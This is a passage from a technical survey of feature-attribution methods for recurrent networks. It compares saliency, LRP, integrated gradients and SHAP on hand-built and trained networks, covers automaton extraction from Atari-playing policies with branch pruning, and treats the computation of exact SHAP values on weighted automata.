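| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Random deletion does so badly because a quarter of all ordered pairs of letters count as "true", and a few remaining letters will usually include one. Saliency, gradient × input and LRP do no better on the automaton network because they highlight only the last letter. Letters are therefore deleted from the end of the string, and a pair near the beginning remains until almost every letter is gone. On aacb, the same methods would look perfect, since deleting the final b is enough.

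Occlusion got a good result, 52.6 per cent, even though it wrongly highlights the c. A method does well on the ablation test if it finds letters whose removal changes the answer, even if the other letters it highlights don't matter. Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counter network but was almost useless on the automaton network, although the two networks give the same answer to every string.

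### Saturation

A gate is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in its input has almost no effect. The slope of the gate's sigmoid function is then close to zero. Hao's permanently open gates have an input of 50, where the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²².

In the automaton network, the forget gates block the direct route from one cell state to the next, so an earlier letter can affect a later step only through the input gates. Because these are saturated, the gradient disappears after a single step, however important the earlier letters are. The section on gradient saliency describes a different case, in which the gradient fades gradually over many steps.

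In the counter network, one more letter can saturate a gate. In acb, the a brings the fifth cell's input gate to about 0.98, where it still has some slope, so gradient × input gives the a some credit. In aacb, the second a pushes the gate so close to 1 that both a's score practically zero. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because its path from zero vectors to the actual letters crosses the range in which the gate opens.

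LRP can also fail when values cancel. If a string for the counting task begins with equal numbers of a's and b's, the cell returns to zero, and LRP gives all those letters a score of zero. Hao loosened the gates slightly so that the cell would not return exactly to zero. With gates at 0.999, the network still made no mistakes, and the share of strings with these zero-scored beginnings fell from nearly 100 per cent with tighter gates to 22 per cent.

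### Same answers, different scores

The counter and automaton networks agree on every string, so changing letters affects both answers in the same way. But occlusion and the gradient methods also depend on how a network responds to inputs that aren't strings, such as zero vectors, blends of letters and tiny changes to a letter's vector. The counter network treats a zero vector as a blank, whereas the automaton network treats it as a restart. LRP runs a network only on the original string, but it passes the score back through the weights and activations, which differ between the two networks. SHAP, which Hao did not test, would score both networks identically if it explained only the true-or-false answers and replaced missing letters with c. It would then give the letters of aacb the same scores for both networks as for the three-state automaton.

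Hao found that the gradient methods gave visibly different heatmaps for the input accb even when versions of the counter network were almost identical. The versions used u = 8, 16 and 64, where u sets the amount that each letter adds to a counter, v = tanh(u), and their values of v differed by less than 0.001. Hao concludes that implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation, doesn't hold in practice.

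The fault in the integrated gradients scores probably comes from the numerical approximation. The letters enter this network only through tanh, and all of them grow at the same rate along the path, so the exact scores depend on u only through v and should be nearly identical for the three versions. A program that samples the path at a limited number of points can easily miss the short stretch where the gate opens, which gets even shorter as u grows. This is a reason to check how many points the calculation uses, rather than evidence against the principle of the method.

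Different scores would be more defensible if they revealed different mechanisms, but a score for each letter describes a mechanism poorly. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two programs, one direct and one with more intermediate steps, into transformers that detect a b directly after an a. Their answers agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 binary strings of up to four letters. To test hypotheses about the mechanism, Lžičař had to specify which internal quantities could vary and compare the predicted effects with those of switching off known parts of the transformer. The correct hypothesis matched these effects almost exactly at intermediate steps, but at the final output, 500 randomly chosen alternatives matched them just as well.

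Trained networks can also differ internally while giving the same answers. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines 30 gated recurrent networks trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It reports that all 30 had perfect accuracy, but that the circuit responsible, by its main measure, had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

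### Are trained networks like this?

One objection to Hao's study is that training might never produce such networks, and there is good evidence for this in ordinary text models. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) found that the gate values of a standard translation LSTM were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) found many forget gates that were above 0.9 most of the time, but none that was consistently below 0.1. Hao's automaton network needs a forget gate that is consistently below 0.1 in every cell.

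Networks trained on formal languages are closer to Hao's. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activations of recurrent networks during training. The units saturated in response, and the hidden states formed clusters with stable, deterministic transitions, even on very long strings. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithms and formal languages. These are also the networks on which automata extraction works best, so Hao's warning applies most directly to people who want to combine the two kinds of explanation.

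The objection is weaker against the counter network, because a trained LSTM can also learn to let an early event open a gate for later ones. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes an LSTM trained to predict the reward in a small game where coins counted only after the player had picked up a moneybag. The LSTM used the moneybag to open the input gate of a coin counter, much as an *a* opens the gate for a later *b*. LRP gave the moneybag no relevance under the rule that ignores gates, but gave it some under two rules that assign gates a share. This LSTM was not entirely typical, because its forget and output gates had been removed.

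Changing the rule does not help on every network. In the same chapter's test on a standard LSTM that classified film reviews, the rules that give gates a share picked out important words hardly better than chance, while the rule that ignores gates was among the best.

### Trained networks with known answers

Another way to test attribution is to train networks on a task so simple that the correct scores are known. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two marked numbers in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. The scores of the two numbers should rise or fall in proportion to their values, and all other numbers should score zero.

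| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, gates get nothing | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP, products split equally | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |

Gradient × input, LRP without gates and occlusion were all nearly perfect on addition, but occlusion failed on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suggest that it failed because the LSTMs had always seen two marked numbers in training and became unreliable when one was missing. Hao's ranking for the automaton network was almost the reverse, with occlusion the only method that did much better than chance. LRP also did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the networks had more memory cells, so these results may not carry over to larger LSTMs.

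Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted a test closer to real text classification. They planted artificial words in film reviews and online comments and used rules to link these words to the label. In the rule most like the running example, the order of two planted words decides the label. They trained bidirectional LSTMs and BERT, a pretrained transformer, on a mixture of original and altered texts. These networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on new texts with planted words, while networks trained only on the original texts scored 50 per cent. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted words at the top.

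Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple rules, and a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT. Details such as the baseline, or whether the method explains a probability or the raw score behind it, could change the results considerably. High accuracy doesn't quite prove that a network uses both words in the ordered rule. Every text in that test contains both, so a network could classify them all correctly by identifying only the first special word. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding a single special word to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels.

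*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested 14 methods on small transformers and convolutional networks trained on 21 tasks. The tasks were built from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, where XOR meant that exactly one input was true, and most included inputs that did not affect the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller counted how often each method ranked at least one necessary input below an irrelevant one, using only networks with perfect test accuracy. Integrated gradients made this mistake least often, in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for KernelSHAP and 48 per cent for attention. No method was reliable on every task, and XOR was generally the hardest because the effect of one input depends on the others.

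These percentages may overstate the methods' errors. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that changing an irrelevant input probably still shifts a trained network's numerical output slightly, even if its answer stays the same, so a small score for that input could be correct. The same uncertainty affects tests on time series with planted patterns, which Huang and colleagues used for ShapeX and which *CoLaX* (2026) uses again. Setting the weights by hand avoids this uncertainty, but training might not produce such networks.

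## Attribution at the decision points of an extracted machine

An extracted automaton can show when the input affects what a network does next, and attribution can then show which part of the input has that effect. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) combined the two for recurrent networks that play Atari video games. They also removed branches from the automata and found that, in all seven games, the automaton played as well without any branches.

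### From a game-playing network to a Moore machine

The first step uses a method that Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) introduced in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. At each step of a game, the network receives an image of the screen. Convolutional layers reduce the image to a vector of features, a GRU uses the features to update its hidden state, and a final layer outputs an action. The method turns this network into a Moore machine, in which each state has an output, here an action.

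Because images, unlike strings, don't consist of separate symbols, the method has to discretise the observations as well as the hidden states. Koul and colleagues do this with two small networks called quantised bottlenecks, one for the features and one for the hidden state. Each learns to reproduce its input after passing it through units that can hold only −1, 0 or 1. If three of these units compute 0.8, 0.2 and −0.9, for example, the bottleneck rounds them to 1, 0 and −1 and reconstructs the input from those values. They insert both bottlenecks into the trained network, and if it then plays worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.

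Each distinct code seen during play becomes a state or an input symbol, and the recorded transitions form the machine's transition table. A bottleneck with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible codes, but fewer than 400 states occurred in Pong.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on three tasks for which they knew the correct machine. The tasks differed in whether they required memory, the current observation, or both. With four combinations of bottleneck sizes per task, the method recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. On Atari games, the rounding in discretisation didn't lower the scores in Pong or Bowling, but the score in Breakout fell from 773 to between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the discretised network didn't press it. Such moments are rare, so the bottlenecks had reconstructed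 them poorly.

Koul and colleagues then reduced each machine to the smallest equivalent one. For Pong, the reduced machine had only three or four states, and each input symbol led to the same state regardless of the current one. They concluded that the network played Pong without using memory.

Danesh and colleagues found these minimal machines hard to interpret because a single state could cover images with nothing obvious in common. In MsPacman, one state covered the start of the game, a moment with a ghost close by, and the end of the game with few rewards left. Minimisation can also create decision points, states where the next state depends on the observation. Suppose a machine moves left twice and then right, with a separate state for each step. If the algorithm merges the two "left" states, the machine has to use the screen to determine when to go right. Minimisation reduced the Boxing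 machine from 1,097 states, none of them decision points, to 14, all of them decision points.

### Finding the decision points

Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the full machine and simplified only its drawing. They replaced each series of states without branches with one arrow, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect, which a person has to mark by hand. Finally, they unrolled loops that the machine went round only once per visit, because these look like decisions about when to leave.

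In the three-state automaton, q0 and q1 are decision points. At q1, for example, the letter b leads to q2, while the letters a and c both leave the state unchanged, so their arrows merge. The state q2 is not a decision point because every letter leaves the automaton in q2.

For Bowling, this procedure reduced 630 states to five decision points. For Pong, the paper's text describes one decision point, but its results table gives two for the machine with larger bottlenecks and none for the machine with smaller ones. Danesh and colleagues don't explain the difference. One of the two points may come from the warm-up period, since removing the start and end of the game reduced MsPacman's count from 34 to 19.

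The counts also depend on the rule for unrolling loops. These games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same images. If the network always chooses its highest-ranked action, the game follows one fixed path, and unrolling every loop would leave no decision points.

### Attribution between two observations

At a decision point, the useful question is why the machine took one branch instead of another. Danesh and colleagues answer it with **differential attention**, which despite its name uses integrated gradients, not attention weights. They take two images, o₁ and o₂, that led to different branches, and use the second as the baseline for the first. Let f be the value of one unit in the observation bottleneck just before rounding. The score of pixel i is

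Sᵢ[f](o₁, o₂) = (o₁ᵢ − o₂ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(o₂ + s(o₁ − o₂))/∂oᵢ ds,

and the scores for all pixels add up to the difference between the two values of the unit:

Σᵢ Sᵢ[f](o₁, o₂) = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

Suppose an image has two pixels and the unit computes f = x₁ − 0.5x₂. The unit's value is 0.8 for the image (0.9, 0.2), which rounds to 1, and 0.2 for the image (0.3, 0.2), which rounds to 0. The first pixel scores 0.6 and the second 0, so the first accounts for the whole difference.

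Danesh and colleagues repeat the calculation for every unit whose rounded value differs between the images, then average the absolute values of the scores into one map. The sum property holds for each unit separately but not for this map, because taking absolute values discards the signs.

Using the other image as the baseline avoids the need for a neutral one, and it suits a question about two branches. However, a pixel that is the same in both images always scores zero, even if the branch depends on it. For example, if the unit computed f = x₁x₂ instead, the first pixel would still get all the credit, although it would have no effect if the second were 0. The method also blends the two images, so a ball whose position differs slightly between them becomes two faint balls, an input that never occurs during play.

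### Removing branches

A branch can depend on the screen without helping the network to play. To find such branches, Danesh and colleagues use **functional pruning**:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at a decision point.
2. Remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most used branch instead.
3. Play the game again. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise, leave it out.
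4. Repeat with the remaining branches and decision points.

In the three-state automaton, pruning would restore the b branch at q1, because without it the automaton would reject every string. If only aacb and acab ever occur, a machine might go to different states after the second letter, and differential attention would correctly identify that letter as the reason. Removing either branch would do no harm in this case, however, because both strings end in acceptance.

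Something similar happened in Pong. The network won every point with a shot that the opponent couldn't return, and reached the maximum score of 21. Its machine passed through the decision point once per point and then entered one of three loops. The images that led to two of these loops were almost identical, and differential attention highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The branch depended on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, although the highlighting could suggest that the network was watching the ball to choose a shot. Pruning removed all but one loop, and the score stayed at 21.

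The attribution could still have been faithful, because the ball's position did affect which loop the machine entered. But it would have been wrong to assume that this choice helped it win. The extracted machine revealed the branch, and attribution showed which pixel differences affected it, but only removing the branch showed that it didn't matter to the score.

The table gives the results for all ten tasks. The Atari rows are for the larger bottlenecks, and the CartPole and Acrobot rows are for the smaller ones.

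| Task | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| SeaQuest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
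| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander, smaller bottlenecks | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |
| Lunar Lander, larger bottlenecks | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

After pruning, every Atari machine performed a fixed series of actions without using the screen. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained with a different algorithm, R2D2. These networks scored far higher on some games (about 380,000 to 390,000 points in SeaQuest), but pruning again removed every decision point without lowering the score.

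### What determinism explains

The Atari result is less surprising than it seems, because in a deterministic game that always starts the same way, replaying the network's recorded actions gives the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that such a fixed series of actions must exist, but point out that training need not produce a network that follows one. Most of the original machines did have branches that depended on the screen, and pruning shows only that these branches were unnecessary.

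Determinism also explains how Koul and colleagues could find that Pong needed no memory while Danesh and colleagues found that it needed no observations. When the game follows a fixed path, the current image and the number of steps taken can each be worked out from the other. Either alone is enough, as with the two a's in aacb, so neither finding shows which one the original network mainly relied on.

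The other three tasks involve chance, and pruning kept some of their decision points. In CartPole, the player moves a cart left or right to balance a pole. The pruned machine mainly switched between a "left" state and a "right" state. Differential attention scored the pole's velocity highest, followed by its angle. Plotting these at the "left" state showed that the machine switched to "right" once the velocity passed a positive threshold. In Acrobot, the player swings a two-part arm up to a given height. The machine pushed one way until the arm could rise no further, then pushed the other way to build momentum.

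These explanations make sense, but pruning did not test all of them. It showed that the remaining branches helped the machine score, but not that the machine took them because of the pole's velocity. The plots support the velocity explanation, and changing only the velocity would have tested it directly.

In Lunar Lander, where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, pruning removed only a few decision points. Distance to the ground was usually the most important measurement, but at the first decision point, horizontal and vertical speed mattered most. An explanation like this may help someone check a particular moment, but about 200 of them are too many to give an overview.

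The method failed on Atari games with added randomness. Different episodes produced mostly different states, so there was no compact machine to analyse. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the discretisation may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many separate sequences of actions and follow whichever best fits the current image. If the second explanation is right, a better bottleneck won't help.

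### Later ways of extracting the machine

Later work has improved the extraction step. *A2* (2019) adapted the bottleneck method to a controller that counteracts disturbances, which required discretising the actions as well. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies three problems with the bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory can't change at random, and training through the rounding step gives biased gradients. Its method, which uses a second network to imitate the original, avoids all three.

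On seven tasks involving chance, the extracted controllers had three memory states and did almost as well as the original networks in most cases. In one pursuit task, the controller scored 0.84 and the network 0.85. Because the researchers had a complete model of each task, they could calculate a controller's expected score exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs. But the pursuit task has about 158,000 possible observations, so a three-state controller needs a table with about 474,000 entries. Attribution could help show which parts of an observation matter in such a table, but the researchers don't attempt this in the paper.

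Loops like those in the Pong machine may be common in recurrent networks that repeat a task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained networks on mazes and video games and let them keep their hidden state from one attempt to the next. The hidden state settled into a closed loop and returned to it after small disturbances. To test whether these loops affected behaviour, they copied the most relevant part of a loop's hidden state into a network and randomised the rest. The network then typically settled on its best route in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the relevant part removed this speed-up. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the loops affect behaviour than a plot of them would, but the tasks restarted repeatedly, and other tasks may not produce loops.

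### Changing the game instead of the machine

Researchers can also test an explanation of a game-playing network by altering the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about such networks that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In Breakout, high saliency around a gap in the bricks had suggested that a network was aiming at the gap. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the saliency did not reliably follow the gap. In the game Amidar, they altered the on-screen score. The network played worse, to varying degrees, but the saliency maps hardly changed.

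Pong shows why changing the game can reveal more than pruning. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a saliency study, had already suggested that a Pong network was exploiting the game's determinism. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found a different shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reasonable. But when they trained another kind of player and converted it to a decision tree, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two heights are almost perfectly correlated.

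Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, and both kinds of player did no better than random play. As in the work of Danesh and colleagues, a symbolic model helped identify what to test, and an intervention confirmed that it mattered. But the tree came from a different player, so it can't show exactly how the original networks used the opponent's position.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 15 games. During training, the game had a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the network's previous action, so a fixed series of actions would not have worked reliably. Blüml and colleagues then changed the games in ways that should not have made them harder, such as stopping the cars on a road the player has to cross. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, while even the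 most robust of the standard networks lost more than half its score in ten.

Pruning alone would probably miss a shortcut like the one in Pong. Removing a branch that depends on the opponent's paddle lowers the score in the original game, so pruning would keep the branch. Only a game in which the paddle no longer follows the ball would show that the network relied on the wrong object.

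## Attribution computed exactly on an automaton

In the Atari experiments, the extracted machine showed which moments needed explaining, and the scores for those moments came from the network. Scores can also be computed from the automaton alone. Its transitions are explicit, so some calculations that would take far too long on a network can be done exactly and quickly. These scores explain the automaton, and they apply to the network only if the two behave alike on the inputs used in the calculation.

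### Influence scores for words

Wei and colleagues score each word in their news automaton by how far it shifts the automaton's output. Each state i has an average output ρᵢ, which lists the probabilities of the seven topics, and a frequency uᵢ. If E_σ[i, j] is the probability that the word σ moves the automaton from state i to state j, the word's influence score is

IS(σ) = Σᵢ uᵢ Σⱼ E_σ[i, j] · (ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

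The inner sum is the average change in output when the automaton reads the word in state i. Suppose the probability of "business" is 0.1 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. If a word moves the automaton from state 1 to state 2 half the time and otherwise leaves it in state 1, the inner sum for "business" in state 1 is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.3. The outer sum averages these changes over all states, giving more weight to the common ones.

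"Basketball" had a high score for sport, "dollar" for business, and "apple" for both business and technology, while "happy" had about the same score for every topic. The ten highest-scoring words for entertainment include "arthur" and "beaver", probably because of two films from 2011. Wei and colleagues take such lists to confirm that the scores find the words the LSTM relies on. The lists are plausible but may not be faithful, especially for rare words, whose matrices consist mostly of filled-in rows.

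One example does test the LSTM directly. The LSTM classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health news with a probability of 98.9 per cent. When Wei and colleagues replaced "exercise" with "sports", the model gave sport a probability of 92.7 per cent, as the influence scores of the two words would suggest. But this is only one sentence, chosen to illustrate the point.

Averaging over states makes the influence score a global explanation, because a word has the same score in every title. In the three-state automaton, the output changes only when the automaton reads b in q1. The letters a and c therefore score 0, and b scores the share of time the automaton spends in q1. If we count the state before each letter in all 81 strings of length four, this share is 11/36, or about 0.31. The b gets this score both in aacb, where it completes the pair, and in bcaa, where it has no effect.

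### The change after each symbol

A local version replaces the average over all states with the states that the automaton occupies while reading one particular string. The vector dₜ = α · A(w₁) ⋯ A(wₜ) gives the probability of each state after t symbols, and dₜ · β is the expected output at that point. The score of symbol t is the change it makes:

dₜ · β − dₜ₋₁ · β.

These scores sum to the final output minus the output before the first symbol, because the intermediate outputs cancel. For a news title, they show how each word shifts the probability of a topic. Computing them takes only one vector-matrix multiplication per word.

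When only the accepting state has an output of 1, the expected output on aacb stays at 0 through aac and rises to 1 at the b, so the b gets all the credit. The first a moves the automaton from q0 to q1, but it gets no credit because both states have an output of 0.

One remedy is to value a state by the chance that the automaton will accept if the remaining letters are random. The first a raises this chance from 33/81 to 57/81, so it now scores 24/81. The other letters score −12/81, −18/81 and 54/81.

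Both versions evaluate each letter with only the earlier letters in place. This left-to-right order is one of 24 in which the letters of aacb could be added back to a blank string, whereas SHAP averages over all 24.

### Exact SHAP values for weighted automata

Computing exact SHAP values is NP-hard in general, so almost certainly no exact method is fast for every model. SHAP estimates can be inaccurate even for small models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the standard SHAP software with exact values on 3,200 inputs to models built from decision trees. The software ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of those inputs.

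Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that weighted automata are an exception. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the string length and the alphabet size, provided that the background distribution is Markovian, meaning that the probability of each symbol depends only on its position and the symbol before it.

A pattern represents each subset of a string's letters, with # wherever a letter is free. For the string abbaa, the pattern #b#a# keeps the second and fourth letters. For aacb, the pattern a##b keeps the first and last letters, and it matches nine strings over a three-letter alphabet. The number of matching strings grows exponentially with the number of free places, so listing them all for every subset is infeasible for long strings.

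Adding matrices before multiplying them avoids the listing. For the three-state automaton, the sum of the three letter matrices is

```
M = A(a) + A(b) + A(c) =  2 1 0
                          0 2 1
                          0 0 3
```

Multiplying (1, 0, 0) by M four times gives (16, 32, 33), so of the 81 strings of length four, 16 end in q0, 32 in q1 and 33 in q2. We get these counts without running the automaton on any of the strings. For the pattern a##b, the product α · A(a) · M · M · A(b) · β is 9, so the automaton accepts all nine matching strings.

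A similar calculation can cover all the subsets at once. To find the SHAP value of the b in aacb with baseline c, it goes through the first three places, where each letter is either kept or replaced with c, and records only the automaton's state and the number of letters kept.

| After the | Subsets that end in q0 | Subsets that end in q1 |
|---|---|---|
| first a | 1 with no letters | 1 with one letter |
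| second a | 1 with no letters | 2 with one letter, 1 with two |
| c | 1 with no letters, 1 with one | 2 with one letter, 3 with two, 1 with three |

Adding the b changes the output only for the six subsets that end in q1. The SHAP formula weights each subset of one or two letters by 1/12 and the subset of three by 1/4, so the b scores 2/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, as before. A string of 100 letters has 2⁹⁹ subsets without the last letter, but this method needs at most 100 counts per state.

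The algorithm of Marzouk and de la Higuera also handles averages over a background distribution. It combines three operations, each of which takes polynomial time:

1. The **product** of two automata runs them side by side and multiplies their values. The combined automaton has one state for every pair of original states.
2. The **projection** uses a weighted transducer, which is a weighted automaton that reads two sequences in parallel. Here it reads a string and a pattern, and gives the probability of the string if only strings that match the pattern can occur. Multiplying this by the original automaton's value and summing over all strings produces a new automaton. This one reads a pattern and returns v(S), the average output for that subset.
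3. The **sum** adds up an automaton's values for all sequences of a given length, as the powers of M do above.

Another automaton gives equal weight to all patterns with the same number of free places. The algorithm takes its product with the automaton for v(S) and sums over all patterns to get the average output for subsets of that size. It then repeats this with letter i free in every pattern, subtracts the second average from the first, and combines the differences for all sizes into the SHAP value.

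The hardest step is computing the conditional probability in the projection, because it requires dividing by the probability of the pattern. Weighted automata can add and multiply, but they can't divide in general. A Markovian background makes the step possible because a pattern's probability splits into one factor for each stretch between kept letters, and the transducer can multiply by the reciprocal of each factor as it reads. Marzouk and de la Higuera assume that all background probabilities are positive, and they report no experiments.

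The automaton may not be worth using for short inputs. A ten-word title has only 1,024 subsets of words, so with a fixed baseline one can run the LSTM on all of them and compute its exact SHAP values. The automaton is more useful when the sequences are longer or the background is a whole distribution.

### Other SHAP variants and harder models

Marzouk and de la Higuera computed conditional SHAP values, in which the missing letters depend on the remaining ones. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues extended the result to interventional values and to values with a fixed baseline in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). For weighted automata, computing either kind takes polynomial time, even if the background is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state determines how likely each letter is. Any finite dataset can serve as such a background.

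Conditional values are NP-hard to compute for a dataset and at least as hard for a hidden Markov model. Interventional values are easier to compute and are also the better choice for studying how a model works.

Averaging a feature's interventional SHAP values over the whole distribution gives a global score, which also takes polynomial time to compute. However, the values for each string add up to its output minus the average output, so the global scores always add up to zero and may be a poor measure of how much a feature matters.

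For recurrent networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional values are NP-hard to compute, even if all letters are independent. The proof uses the sum of the values. With random letters as the background, this sum equals the network's output on the string minus the share of all strings of that length that the network accepts. A fast method for computing the values would therefore also quickly determine whether the network accepts at least one string of that length.

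That question is hard because it can encode the closest-string problem, the problem of deciding whether some string differs from each of several given strings in at most k places. A recurrent network can count the mismatches with each given string as it reads, and accept only if no count exceeds k.

Exact SHAP values are still hard to compute with a fixed baseline. A recurrent network can imitate a vote in which members have different numbers of votes, and a member's SHAP value is then above zero only if that member can ever change the outcome. It is also hard to decide whether a member can. These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates for a particular network.

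*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) covers a larger family of models, tensor networks. A tensor network stores a huge table, with an entry for each possible input, as a set of small connected arrays. If the arrays form a chain, with one for each position, the model is a tensor train. A weighted automaton that reads strings of a fixed length is a tensor train with the same array at every position.

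They prove that a computer with enough parallel processors can find a tensor train's SHAP values in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length. The processors multiply neighbouring matrices simultaneously. For aacb, one processor computes A(a) · A(a) while another computes A(c) · A(b), and then one of them multiplies the results. The theorem also covers linear recurrent networks and decision trees. For tensor networks with arbitrary connections, computing SHAP values is again hard.

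The paper also covers feed-forward networks whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. Computing SHAP is hard for these even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width (the number of units per layer) stays below a fixed limit. The limit has to be small in practice, because the running time contains the factor Rᵂ, where W is the width and R is the number of inputs that must agree before a unit switches on. With R = 10 and W = 50, this factor is 10⁵⁰.

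### From the automaton back to the network

An exact SHAP value for the automaton may be wrong for the network. Suppose that their outputs differ by at most e on every input. Their SHAP values then differ by at most 2e:

1. For any set S, v(S) is either one output or an average of outputs, so the automaton's v(S) and the network's differ by at most e.
2. The effect of adding symbol i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Each term is off by at most e, so the effect is off by at most 2e.
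3. The SHAP value is a weighted average of these effects with weights that add up to 1, so it is also off by at most 2e.

The gap between two symbols' scores is also off by at most 2e, because it is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the sets S that contain neither symbol. If e is 0.05, the automaton ranks two symbols in the right order whenever its scores for them differ by more than 0.1.

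The condition is demanding because "every input" includes the altered strings, many of which never occur in real data. Testing a sample of inputs gives only a lower bound on e. If the outputs are only 0 and 1, a single disagreement makes e equal to 1. The error bound is then 2, which is useless because no score can be wrong by more than 2.

High average agreement on labels does not guarantee this. Among strings of length four, the three-state automaton and the narrow network disagree only on accb. With random letters as the background, the first and second a's of aacb score 13/81 and 6/81 under the automaton, but 10/81 and 16/81 under the network, so this one disagreement reverses which a scores higher. With baseline c, the automaton's score for the second a is off by 1/3, because accb is then one of only eight strings in the calculation.

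SHAP values are additive, which also offers a way to correct such errors. The network's output is the automaton's output plus the difference between the two, so the network's SHAP values are the automaton's SHAP values plus those of the difference. One could compute the automaton's values exactly and estimate the rest with KernelSHAP, which would require running the network many times. The estimated values and their sampling error are small if the automaton is close to the network on the altered strings, and large estimates would show that it is not.

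### Can SHAP mislead about relevance?

Huang and Marques-Silva object to exact SHAP values too. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They argue that irrelevant features should score zero and relevant features should have nonzero scores. With random letters, the SHAP values for aacb violate the first condition, because the irrelevant c scores −8/81. That is further from zero than the 6/81 of the second a, which is relevant.

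Their example has three inputs that can each be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the model outputs the second input; otherwise, it outputs the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values guarantee an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is 1/8.

For (1, 1, 1), the first two values guarantee an output of 1, and so do the last two. All three inputs are therefore relevant, but the first has a SHAP value of exactly 0. Fixing it raises the expected output if only the second input is already fixed and lowers it by the same amount if only the third is, so the effects cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of such inputs.

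The objection is convincing if the reader thinks a score measures whether a feature matters to the verdict at all. It is weaker if the reader knows that the score compares the c with a random letter, but someone who sees only a heatmap is unlikely to interpret the score that way.

Later work attributes the problem to the definition of v(S), not to Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) propose other definitions, such as setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature score zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and that the method also work for classes without numerical values.

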